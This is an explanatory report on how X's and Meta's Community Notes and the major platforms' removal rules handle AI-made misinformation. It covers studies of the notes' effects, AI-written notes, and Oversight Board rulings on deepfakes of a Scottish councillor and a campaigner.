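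The number of notes is also a poor guide to whether they reach the posts that most need them. In September 2026, Indicator looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its program is newer than X's, and that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as its fact-checking program labelled. Meta can add notes to more posts and still miss most of those AFP checked, because volunteers choose different posts from professionals. Meta has since begun to extend the system to sixteen Latin American countries.

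### Agreement is not accuracy

The Community Notes formula measures whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful, not whether the note is true. The hope is that they will mostly agree on accurate notes, but this is least likely when one side wants to believe the falsehood.

DiResta (2026) gives a clear example in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. After the Los Angeles primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, the Associated Press feed had updated in two steps, sixty seconds apart, and someone had taken a screenshot between them. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The county's records were public, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration called the claim false.

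Volunteers and AI tools wrote 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but none of the 60 appeared. The corrections had plenty of ratings, but the raters were split, much like the two camps in the worked example. A note with an intercept of 0.3 stays hidden however many ratings it gets.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that the method itself causes this. The German study also found that polarising posts rarely get a published note, partly because too few German speakers take part to supply raters from both sides.

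Wojcik and colleagues accepted this drawback from the start because they valued precision (showing few bad notes) over recall (showing every good one). They argued that a bad note under a popular post could harm users and Twitter's reputation, and that a correction is of little use if only one party trusts it. In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users, Republicans found notes chosen by the bridging method about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen in simpler ways, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful.

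In a second survey, in April 2022, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. Outside evidence also suggests that notes on X are usually accurate, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be correct.

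This is a good defence of the notes that appear, but the surveys are less conclusive than they look, because Twitter's own staff ran them and the second tested only 46 notes. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. Surveys of selected notes also can't measure the harm from holding back others. In Los Angeles, holding notes back led to 25 million views without a correction.

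The objection matters much more for some kinds of AI-made misinformation than for others. DiResta lists AI-generated images among the subjects where notes work well, along with scams and miracle cures, because no political camp has a stake in them. People of any party can agree that a bridge is still standing, so the main problem with a note on the bridge video is the delay. A fake recording of a candidate admitting to election fraud would be a harder case, because one camp would have a reason to rate the correction down and the recording might matter most in the last hours before a vote.

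Laprevotte's rule would speed up the bridge note but probably not the one about the candidate, because the rule also requires support from both sides. DiResta prefers using notes alongside professional fact-checkers, who can check a claim against the official count without waiting for both sides to agree.

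## What a displayed note changes

A note leaves a post up. X's published recommendation code doesn't penalise a post for having a note, according to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026). If the bridge video spreads less after its note appears, that is mainly because readers decide not to share it or its author deletes it.

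### Sharing after the note

Reposting slows as a post ages, even without a note. A post that gets 500 reposts in the hour before its note and 200 in the hour after might have got 200 anyway, so researchers need to estimate how many it would have got without the note.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes. For each post whose note appeared, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared, with weights chosen to match the real post's engagement up to the moment of the note. After that point, the average estimates the engagement the post would have had without a note, and the difference between the two is the note's estimated effect.

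The table gives the estimates from the study's preprint, *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*.

| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46% | 11% |
| Likes | 44% | 13% |
| Replies | 23% | 7% |
| Views | 14% | 6% |

Views fell least, so most people who would have seen the post still saw it, but with a correction underneath. Repost chains also became shorter, as fewer people shared a post that had reached them through several earlier reposts.

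Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues used a simpler form of matching on a larger collection of English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each noted post with a similar one that had no visible note, based on details such as the author's follower count and the post's topic. They treated the second post as if it had received a note at the same age, then compared the change in reposting between the two, a method called difference-in-differences. Noted posts received 61.2% fewer reposts than expected over the next twelve hours. The reduction was 36% in the first hour and 67% by the twelfth, perhaps because each person who decides not to share a post also keeps it from their own followers.

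The two estimates, 46% and 61%, differ too much to give a single reliable figure, but both are large. They are also much larger than the effects of AI labels on what survey participants said they would share.

### Why the total falls so little

An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), reached a much less encouraging result. It looked at the total retweets and likes of 30,267 English tweets, comparing tweets with successful notes before and after the notes became public. Only people in the pilot program could see notes until October 2022, when they became public in the United States. They became public worldwide that December.

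After the American launch, tweets with successful notes received 35.5% fewer retweets than expected, based on other disputed tweets. But retweets of tweets that contributors had defended as accurate also fell, by 39.5%. No note appeared under those tweets, so notes couldn't have caused that fall. When the researchers compared the noted tweets with the defended ones, they found no significant effect from either launch.

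This is compatible with the later studies. The published coefficients imply that the American launch reduced retweets of noted tweets by about 17% compared with the defended ones, but the data are consistent with anything from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. A study of that size could not reliably detect a true reduction of 11 or 15%.

The researchers' explanation was that notes came too late. Other research had found that a typical tweet gets half of its views within about 80 minutes, and the fastest note in their data took just over 80 minutes to appear. The average delay after the worldwide launch was 2.2 days.

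A note that sharply reduces later reposts can still have a small effect on the total if it appears late. Suppose the bridge video would get 10,000 reposts without a note, and a note halves the reposts still to come.

| Note appears after | Reposts already made | Reposts after the note | Final total | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2,500 | 3,750 | 6,250 | 38% |
| 6 hours | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 25% |
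| 18 hours | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 48 hours | 9,800 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The note is equally persuasive in every row. At 18 hours, close to the typical delay on X, 80% of the reposts have already happened, so halving the remaining 20% prevents only a tenth of all reposts.

The overall reduction in reposts is the note's effect on later reposts multiplied by the share of reposts still to come when the note appears, so dividing the overall reduction by the note's effect gives that share. For Slaughter and colleagues, it is 11.4 divided by 45.7, or about 25%. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found an overall reduction of 14.9%, which gives about 24%. These figures are rough because they come from averages, but in both studies about three-quarters of reposts came before the note.

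The 14.9% is an average across posts, and popular posts seem to have lost more. The average noted post received 1,792 reposts instead of a predicted 2,222, a 19% cut in the total. However, the researchers recorded reposts for only 36 hours after each post and needed twelve hours of data after each note, so their main comparison could include only posts noted within about a day. It covers roughly 20,450 of the 36,082 noted posts. If the 14.9% comes from the same group, the average for all noted posts must be lower.

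Showing notes sooner would help a great deal. In the same team's simulation, showing every note two hours after the post cut total reposts by 52.3%, while notes shown after more than 24 hours made no significant difference. Slaughter and colleagues likewise found the largest reductions over a post's lifetime where notes appeared soonest.

Warnings from professional fact-checkers follow the same pattern. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues cite internal Meta data suggesting that labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%. Meta reported that later sharing fell by about 80% once it had both labelled and demoted a post.

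### How readers respond

Notes reduced reposting by almost the same amount among left-leaning and right-leaning users (62.5% and 62.6%). People who often encountered misinformation responded as much as others. The reader's relationship with the author mattered more. Notes reduced reposting by 68% among users who had never interacted with the author, compared with 59% among those who had. Notes also had less effect on posts from verified accounts and accounts with many followers, and on posts about politics or health.

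Even when raters agree to show a note, it may have the least effect where a falsehood has a loyal audience, such as a politician's followers.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) summarises research finding that notes led to more negative and angry replies. Since replies fell overall in the study by Slaughter and colleagues, a post with a note may get fewer but more hostile replies.

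Notes seem to work partly because they explain why a post is misleading. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts, some misleading and some accurate, to 1,810 Americans. The misleading posts carried either a bare warning (attributed to experts or to other users) or a written note explaining what was wrong. Participants across the political spectrum trusted the notes more than the bare warnings, and the notes helped them identify misleading posts.

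Most of that extra trust came from the explanation rather than greater faith in ordinary users. This fits the Dutch experiment, in which the source of a correction made little difference. It also suggests that platforms that prefer their own warnings could easily improve them by adding a sentence of evidence and a link, neither of which an "AI-generated" label provides.

### Authors who delete

A post's author can stop it from spreading by deleting it. Two studies measured whether displayed notes prompt this, using the score of 0.40 that a note needs to appear. A note that scores 0.41 is hardly better than one that scores 0.39, but only the first becomes public. If authors delete posts much more often when the note scores just above 0.40 than when it scores just below, the public display is the likely cause.

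Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that the odds of an author having deleted a post jumped by 94.3% at the threshold where its note became visible. Suspensions did not jump there, which supports X's statement that notes do not trigger enforcement of its other rules.

The second study, *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, covered 264,600 posts from the summer of 2024 and early 2025. It found that a public note made deletion 32% more likely, according to *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, a University of Rochester article about the research. Suppose 5 in 100 users would have deleted their posts anyway. With a note, that number would rise to about 9 based on the first study's result and 6 or 7 based on the second's, so most users would still leave their posts up.

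The Rochester article attributes deletion mainly to concern for reputation. Verified users were particularly quick to delete, and posts came down sooner when notes appeared earlier. The woman who posted the bridge video from a throwaway account may ignore the note.

### What authors post next

An author who deletes one post doesn't necessarily become more careful. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, or before and after an equivalent moment for accounts whose notes stayed hidden. They used a language model to judge whether a sample of the accounts' other posts was misleading, and found that displayed notes did not detectably reduce later misleading posts.

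After a note first appeared on an account's post, the account's posting rate did not change (the estimate was −0.1%, with a plausible range from −2.7% to +2.6%). The researchers also detected no fall in misleading posts.

After a note was displayed, the quarter of accounts with the most misleading records before the note posted 10.2% more than expected. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, but that increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest increase was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic (11.9%), and it remained significant after the correction. The misleading share of these users' posts did not change. They may have moved to subjects that attract fewer notes, or simply posted more of everything.

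The researchers could study only accounts that were still accessible, so the study leaves out anyone X had suspended by then. They also couldn't tell whether an author noticed the note or resented it.

Notes may affect an author's audience more than the author. Zhou, Hou and colleagues found that engagement with authors rose shortly after a note and fell in the long term. Chuai, Renault and colleagues found fewer reposts and replies per post in the first week. These short-term results conflict, possibly because the first study's engagement figures include people who came to argue or look.

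### AI-made images and video

None of these studies reports the effect of notes on AI-made posts separately, and Drolsbach and Pröllochs list that effect as a question for future research. The nearest available result concerns posts with any image or video, but it is unusable as published because the paper is inconsistent. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues report in their results that notes had a smaller effect on posts with media, but write in their discussion that media "significantly amplified" the effect.

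There are reasons to expect notes to work well on AI-made posts. Notes are weaker on politics, health and large accounts, and AI-made misinformation is less often about politics or health. It also comes from smaller accounts in the revised version of Drolsbach and Pröllochs's paper, where the authors average about 596,000 followers against 882,000 for other misleading posts. (The earlier version had the averages the other way round.)

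However, Chrysidis and colleagues found that volunteers are slower to propose notes on AI-made media, and a delay early in a post's life reduces a note's effect. Since these posts mostly attract likes, many viewers may scroll on without looking for a correction. A joke image may keep its likes even after people know it is fake.

### What matching leaves open

Matching can balance only what researchers can measure. Suppose a newspaper reports at noon that the bridge is still standing. Its story persuades some people not to share the video and gives raters the evidence they need, so the note appears at one o'clock. A study would attribute the whole slowdown to the note, although the newspaper caused part of it. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues checked that noted and unnoted posts followed similar paths in the hours before the note, but this check can't rule out the effect of an event that happens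 at almost the same time as the note.

A note may also lead someone to share an unnoted copy of the same video instead. The falsehood is then shared just as often, even though the noted post gets one fewer repost.

A platform could settle much of this by deciding at random whether or when a note appears. Twitter ran small tests like this during the pilot, and people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading tweet, according to Chrysidis and colleagues. Those tests compared individual users, so they could not measure the further reposts a note prevents by keeping a post from reaching a user's followers. To measure the total effect, a platform would have to randomise by post rather than by user, and count copies of each post too. The same test could show whether notes change what authors do next.

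Withholding an accurate note for a day would be hard to justify, especially on a post about an emergency. But X already delays every successful note by 30 to 60 minutes. If it randomized the delay within that range for each post and published the results, researchers could measure the effect of showing a note up to half an hour sooner, without delaying notes longer than X does now.

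## Community Notes written by AI

Notes appear late partly because a volunteer has to notice a post, research it and write a note. Since September 2025, X has let software do that work. AI now writes more than half of the notes that X shows, although people still decide which ones appear.

### How an AI writer gets in

Anyone can build an AI writer, but it needs its own X account with a verified email address and phone number. It receives posts and submits notes on them through X's programming interface. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

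A new AI writer starts with practice notes that raters don't see. Software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A third check uses a model to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the claim without adding opinion. None of these checks tests whether a note is true. Of 65 accounts that began this test, 32 went on to submit notes for rating.

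X then limits how many notes each writer can submit based on its hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes that ended up Helpful minus the share that ended up Not Helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Among human notes that attract enough ratings, an average of 10.4% end up Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

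Users determine which posts AI writers see. They can formally request a note, and X also counts signals such as a reply asking "@grok is this true?". X sorts the posts into four feeds by the strength of these signals. The smallest feed gets about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. Only writers with a good record can see the largest. The median post is ten hours old when it reaches the smallest feed and three hours old when it reaches the largest.

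Purple text on the rating form and on the note's own page identifies a Community Note as AI-generated. Miller and colleagues don't mention a similar label where the note appears under a post, so ordinary readers may not know that AI wrote it. People rate AI-written notes, and the same scoring rule applies to them as to human-written notes.

### From a tenth to more than half

In November 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center counted eight AI accounts, which wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day (CJR, *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers*, 2025). Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, then launched a public tracker and predicted that AI would write half of all Helpful notes by December 2026, a share it reached in May.

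| Period | AI's share of Helpful notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| January 2026 | About 18% | Indicator |
| Early February 2026 | 22.9% | Silverman and Mantzarlis |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts alone | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52%, from X's own writer alone | Miller and colleagues |

Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* also counts notes that AI and people wrote together. Its seven-day average was 53.6% in a reading from about May, down from a peak of 58.8% on 5 May. In X's June data, 59% of posts with a Helpful note had one written by AI, which suggests a similar or slightly higher share.

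DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reported in October that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Indicator's description of the people behind the eight accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers left out X, the largest operator. Miller and colleagues had said in September that X's "Community Writer", built on versions of its Grok model, uses several accounts. Their figures imply that it submitted about 1,400 notes a day in June, nearly three times the limit for one account.

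### A trial on the live platform

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested the quality of AI notes by running their own AI note writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system wrote no note for about 36% of the posts it processed and submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 others. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers compared the AI and human notes using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

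They divided the raters into three groups using the viewpoint score that X's software gives each person, which roughly matches political leaning. The table shows the average share of each note's ratings that were Helpful.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, but the preference was weaker among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right. In the study's main model, the preference disappears at a viewpoint score of about 0.55 on the right and −1 on the left. A note on a divisive subject may need the support of these strongly partisan raters.

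Although the AI notes were rated better, X showed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes then collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the scoring rule holds back notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.

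Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that would have appeared did not differ significantly. When someone rated both an AI and a human note on the same post, the ratings matched 71% of the time. Raters seem to find AI notes about as good as human ones, or a little better.

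The AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It had no reverse image search and could not check for Google's SynthID watermark, so it was poorly equipped to tell whether an image was fake.

### Why the larger study favours AI

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports a much bigger gap between AI and human notes. It covers seven months of X's public data, from September 2025 to March 2026. In that data, 27 AI accounts were enrolled, 24 of them active, and they had written 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human notes.

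However, these notes were mostly on different posts. AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. About 18% of human notes also say that a post is not misleading, a type of note that AI writers cannot submit.

Li and Bakker's results suggest that the choice of posts strongly affects how often X shows notes. On the posts their AI writer had selected, X showed 18.0% of human-written notes. That is twice the average for human notes in the R Street study and equal to that study's figure for AI notes.

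The R Street researchers also found that AI notes flagged manipulated media about three times as often as human notes (39.4% against 13.3%), and suggested that AI has a natural advantage in detecting it. But the higher rate doesn't show that the flags were correct, and Li and Bakker's trial gives little support for such an advantage.

All of these studies measure what raters thought of the notes, and none had experts check the notes for accuracy. The research that found notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be almost always correct dates from 2024, before AI writers joined.

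### What AI speeds up

AI can speed up note writing. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. One in ten posts in the largest feed gets there within nine minutes of being posted. If enough people asked Grok about the bridge video, an AI writer could draft a correction while the video was still spreading.

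The note would then need ratings like any other. The R Street researchers found that, among notes that received a verdict, the median time to get one was 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human-written notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

AI note writers can also have trouble finding evidence. DiResta built one to correct false claims about American elections and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Her bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere, whereas a human volunteer could read it on the government website.

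A clearer benefit of AI-written notes is that more posts get corrected. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by AI. Many of these posts would probably have gone uncorrected if either people or AI had not written notes.

### Too few raters

The number of notes can grow much faster than the number of volunteers who rate them. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear, and 54% of the notes still undecided in June had fewer.

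The R Street researchers counted 7,040 AI notes that lacked enough ratings, and estimated that 6,193 of them would have become Helpful with more. The estimate assumes these notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, which is probably too generous.

Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses raters' time sparingly. It estimates which posts are likely to get a Helpful note, discards weak drafts and deletes submitted notes that start badly. In June, it produced 52% of the Helpful notes while using 22% of all ratings.

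Since February 2026, X has also let people and AI write notes together. A request from an experienced contributor can prompt Grok to draft a "Collaborative Note", which other contributors rate and suggest changes to. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people took part.

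The R Street researchers propose adding AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than a person's. That would relieve the shortage of raters, but it would weaken X's main argument for allowing AI writers, that people decide which notes appear.

### Mistakes at scale

An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the wrong note about the "No Kings" protest footage. The rating rule kept X from publishing the note, but people shared screenshots of it, and CJR reports that Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post he later deleted. Raters also stopped a note that placed a September 2025 incident "after Trump's presidency ended".

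A more common fault is correcting posts that need no correction. In the R Street data, raters gave "note not needed" as the reason in 50.6% of Not Helpful ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% on human notes. One AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Such notes waste raters' time even if X never shows them.

Thousands of volunteers make different mistakes, but a blind spot in one AI system can affect half of the notes on the platform. The Community Writer compares each draft with its 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, so it can learn to avoid errors that raters rejected, but not errors that raters on both sides accepted. X trained one of its two writing models on what raters had found helpful, which is a good guide to accuracy only if raters are hard to fool.

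### X as the main writer

The R Street researchers warned that a few anonymous operators could introduce a consistent bias or sharply reduce the number of notes by leaving. Community Notes began as an alternative to having a company judge its users' claims, but X now drafts about half of the published corrections, so the concern about bias applies mainly to X.

Miller and colleagues stress that their writer has the same interface and limits as any other, and that its code is public. These safeguards let outsiders inspect the writer and raters reject its notes. But X still chooses the model, the training data and the rules that every writer must follow, and even a fair rating process can only choose among proposed notes.

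### Are people leaving?

Human participation was already falling when AI began writing notes. According to Indicator, between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024. The number mostly declined in 2025, although 8% more people wrote notes in Japanese. The R Street researchers found that the number of human notes then held steady, at 54,000 to 70,000 a month, and concluded that AI was adding to human work rather than displacing it.

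Miller and colleagues agree, and report that X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Their figures suggest that the number of human-written notes has nevertheless fallen. X now publishes 186 notes for every 100 it published a year earlier. If AI still writes at least 52% of them, as it did in June, people write at most about 89, a fall of at least about 11%. Some human notes may have gone unpublished because they competed with AI notes for ratings.

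Miller and colleagues believe that when only an AI note exists, volunteers have seen it, liked it and decided not to write another. If so, some of them would otherwise have written one. The AI note saves them effort, but Indicator suggests it may also weaken people's incentive to contribute. Keith Coleman, who leads the program at X, told Indicator that people "clearly value notes from AI writers". The 29 fact-checkers whom Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* saw AI writers as useful support but not a replacement.

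### Manipulating the ratings

Human raters decide which notes appear, so anyone who wants to control the notes has to influence the ratings. De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system, and Indicator has investigated what it calls a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes. X's rule against counting suspiciously similar raters separately is a partial defence, because it works only when X detects the group.

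Laprevotte's tests showed that blocking a note is much easier than forcing its publication under X's current rules. The Community Writer might make blocking easier still, because it can withdraw a note after three or four ratings if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. A few hostile early raters could therefore get an accurate correction removed before most others see it. The model takes the raters' viewpoints into account, which should help when all the hostile raters are on one side. The Community Writer may also try a revised note one and three hours later, but on a fast-moving post that delay could make the correction much less effective.

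## Removing individual posts

Removing a false post is harsher than adding a Community Note, which leaves the post online. Most platforms reserve removal for posts that break a rule against a specific harm, and they seldom remove a post just because AI made it. Large social networks usually delete a deepfake only if it is hateful, sexual, fraudulent, dangerous or an impersonation.

### What the rules require

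Meta removes misinformation mainly when expert partners judge that a claim is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, or when it interferes with voting or a census. Meta may label other false posts or show them to fewer people, but it leaves them up unless they break a different rule, such as the one on hate speech.

The imminent-harm test is hard to meet, even in wartime. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concerns a fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa, Israel. A Facebook page posing as a news source posted the video two days into the June 2025 war, and it drew more than 700,000 views. The Board found that the video could mislead the public at a critical time and that Meta should have labeled it "High Risk AI", but agreed that it did not meet the threshold for removal. In the Board's view, AI output should not be restricted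 just because it is misleading.

The other three platforms draw the line in different places.

| Platform | When it can remove a realistic AI-made post |
|---|---|
| Meta | The post is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, interferes with voting or a census, or breaks another rule |
| TikTok | The post shows a fake crisis event or fake authoritative source, a private adult without permission, or a public figure in certain situations, such as a false endorsement |
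| X | The post is deceptive and likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues |
| YouTube | The post misleads viewers and poses a serious risk of grave harm, or a person whose face or voice it imitates makes a successful complaint |

TikTok's rule is the strictest of the four because it applies even to posts that carry an AI label. The bridge video shows a disaster that never happened, so TikTok could delete it. Meta would probably treat it like the Haifa video. X and YouTube would decide based on the likely harm, such as whether the video might send ambulances the wrong way.

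### The councillor who never said it

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an album attacking a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. It included a short video, apparently AI-generated, in which she seemed to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people did that too. The video looked realistic, but the sound did not quite match her face. The album also included a genuine photograph of her and several other women at a protest against the far right, with their names. The caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence.

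The councillor and one other person reported the video. Meta's systems did not send their reports to a human reviewer, and nobody reviewed their appeals. The other person then took the case to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Meta's specialists looked at the video only after the Board selected the case, and they decided to leave it up without a label.

The table lists Meta's reasons, taken from the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, beside the findings in the Board's 17 September ruling, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026).

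| Question | Meta | The Board |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hate speech? | No, because it describes the actions of some refugees | Yes, by a majority, because it accuses refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes |
| Is it bullying? | No, because the ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" does not protect adult public figures | No, because an elected official gets less protection than a private person |
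| Should Meta remove it as misinformation? | No, because no partner organisation had flagged it as likely to cause imminent harm, and it did not interfere with an election | No, by a majority |
| Does it need a "High Risk AI" label? | No, because it was satire, had little engagement and did not appear during an election or crisis | Yes, by a majority |

The Board therefore ordered Meta to remove the video because of its statements about refugees, not because it was made with AI or because the councillor had never said the words. Under the majority's reasoning, a fake of her announcing the closure of a popular school would have stayed online with a label. The councillor said the words contradicted everything she stood for and damaged her integrity, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), but that harm was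 not the ground for removal.

Board members disagreed about both the removal and the label. Some thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views rather than refugees, and that political speech should be harder to remove. Some thought the ordinary "AI Info" label would have been enough. Others would have removed the video as misinformation, because the harm was grave and Meta applies too few AI labels for a label to be a realistic alternative.

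### Why the Board called Meta's rules inadequate

The Oversight Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate to address the rapid rise of AI-generated content" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Its criticism was mainly about labels.

Only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply a "High Risk AI" label, and they must review the post first. The councillor's reports never reached a human reviewer, so the video could not get one. Meta then cited the video's low engagement as a reason not to label it. The Haifa video had many views, but Meta's staff looked at it only after the Board had selected the case, and decided that it was too late for a label to matter.

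Meta's other reason was satire, which it has also cited during an election. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) concerns an eight-second fake of Péter Magyar raging about automated campaign calls. Meta left the video unlabelled because it seemed intended to be funny. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) responded that Meta should label any video that poses a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

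The Board had asked for a "High-Risk" label on an altered protest video in November 2025, while agreeing that the post could stay up. After the councillor ruling, it asked Meta to:

- use the "High Risk AI" label more widely and publish more data about AI labels;
- show posts with that label lower in users' feeds;
- put a warning screen in front of some AI-generated content;
- penalise accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content more heavily.

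*Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) reports these proposals. *Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026) notes that the Board also wants Meta to prioritize AI content that users report. That change might have helped the councillor most, because her complaint failed when Meta's software did not select it for human review.

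### The campaigner and Meta's reply

On the same day, the Board ruled on a video of a young Muslim woman in Europe who had volunteered for a campaign on women's health. Someone had altered a news interview so that she appeared to claim to hold an official health post, do absurd exercises and give dietary advice while eating junk food. Altered images and videos mocking her had drawn tens of millions of views across the internet.

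Unlike the councillor, she was a private individual, so Meta's ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" applied to people like her. But Meta said the ban did not cover a fabricated account of what someone had done. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as bullying, and asked it to extend the ban to deepfakes that show private people saying or doing things they never said or did.

In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta promised to comply with that ruling within seven days. It also said it would act on identical posts in the same context where technically and operationally possible, and would review the recommendations and respond to them. It has to respond within 60 days, in this case by mid-November, but does not have to accept them.

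The penalties that Meta introduced on 2 December cover some of the same cases, but they apply only to undisclosed AI use. If someone posted the councillor video again with an AI label, only the hate speech rule would prohibit it.

### Helping people find their imitations

People can't report fakes of themselves that they haven't seen, so YouTube offers likeness detection, which it opened to creators in its partner programme in October 2025. A creator proves her identity with an official document and a short video of her face, and YouTube's software then searches other people's uploads for matches. She reviews the results, which can include genuine clips of her, and asks YouTube to remove any imitation that breaks its privacy rules. YouTube considers parody and satire when deciding. In March 2026, it also introduced a tool to help public figures report fake videos, according to SentiSense's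 *Meta's Oversight Board Demands Better AI-Content Moderation Policy* (2026).

TikTok followed in November with a feature aimed at politicians, also called "Likeness detection", as Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) reports. Meta has tested facial recognition for the narrower purpose of catching scams that use celebrities' faces, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake scams*.

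These tools make it easier to find fakes but don't change the rules for removing them. The councillor had already found the video and reported it to Meta and the police. A face-matching tool also wouldn't help with the bridge video, because it doesn't imitate anyone.

In a June 2026 case about a sexualised deepfake of a private person, the Oversight Board ordered removal and said that Meta should let verified accounts of friends and relatives report such posts on a victim's behalf. Experts the Board consulted said that victims benefit most from rapid removal and from systems that don't rely on them to report the posts themselves, according to the Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*.

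The Board also recommended that Meta treat signs of AI generation as evidence that the person shown did not consent. This is one of the few situations in which AI origin counts towards removal.

### Nearly all removals, on paper

The EU database of moderation decisions suggests that removal is already the normal response. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and that Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of that content. Sekwenz found a similar pattern across more platforms.

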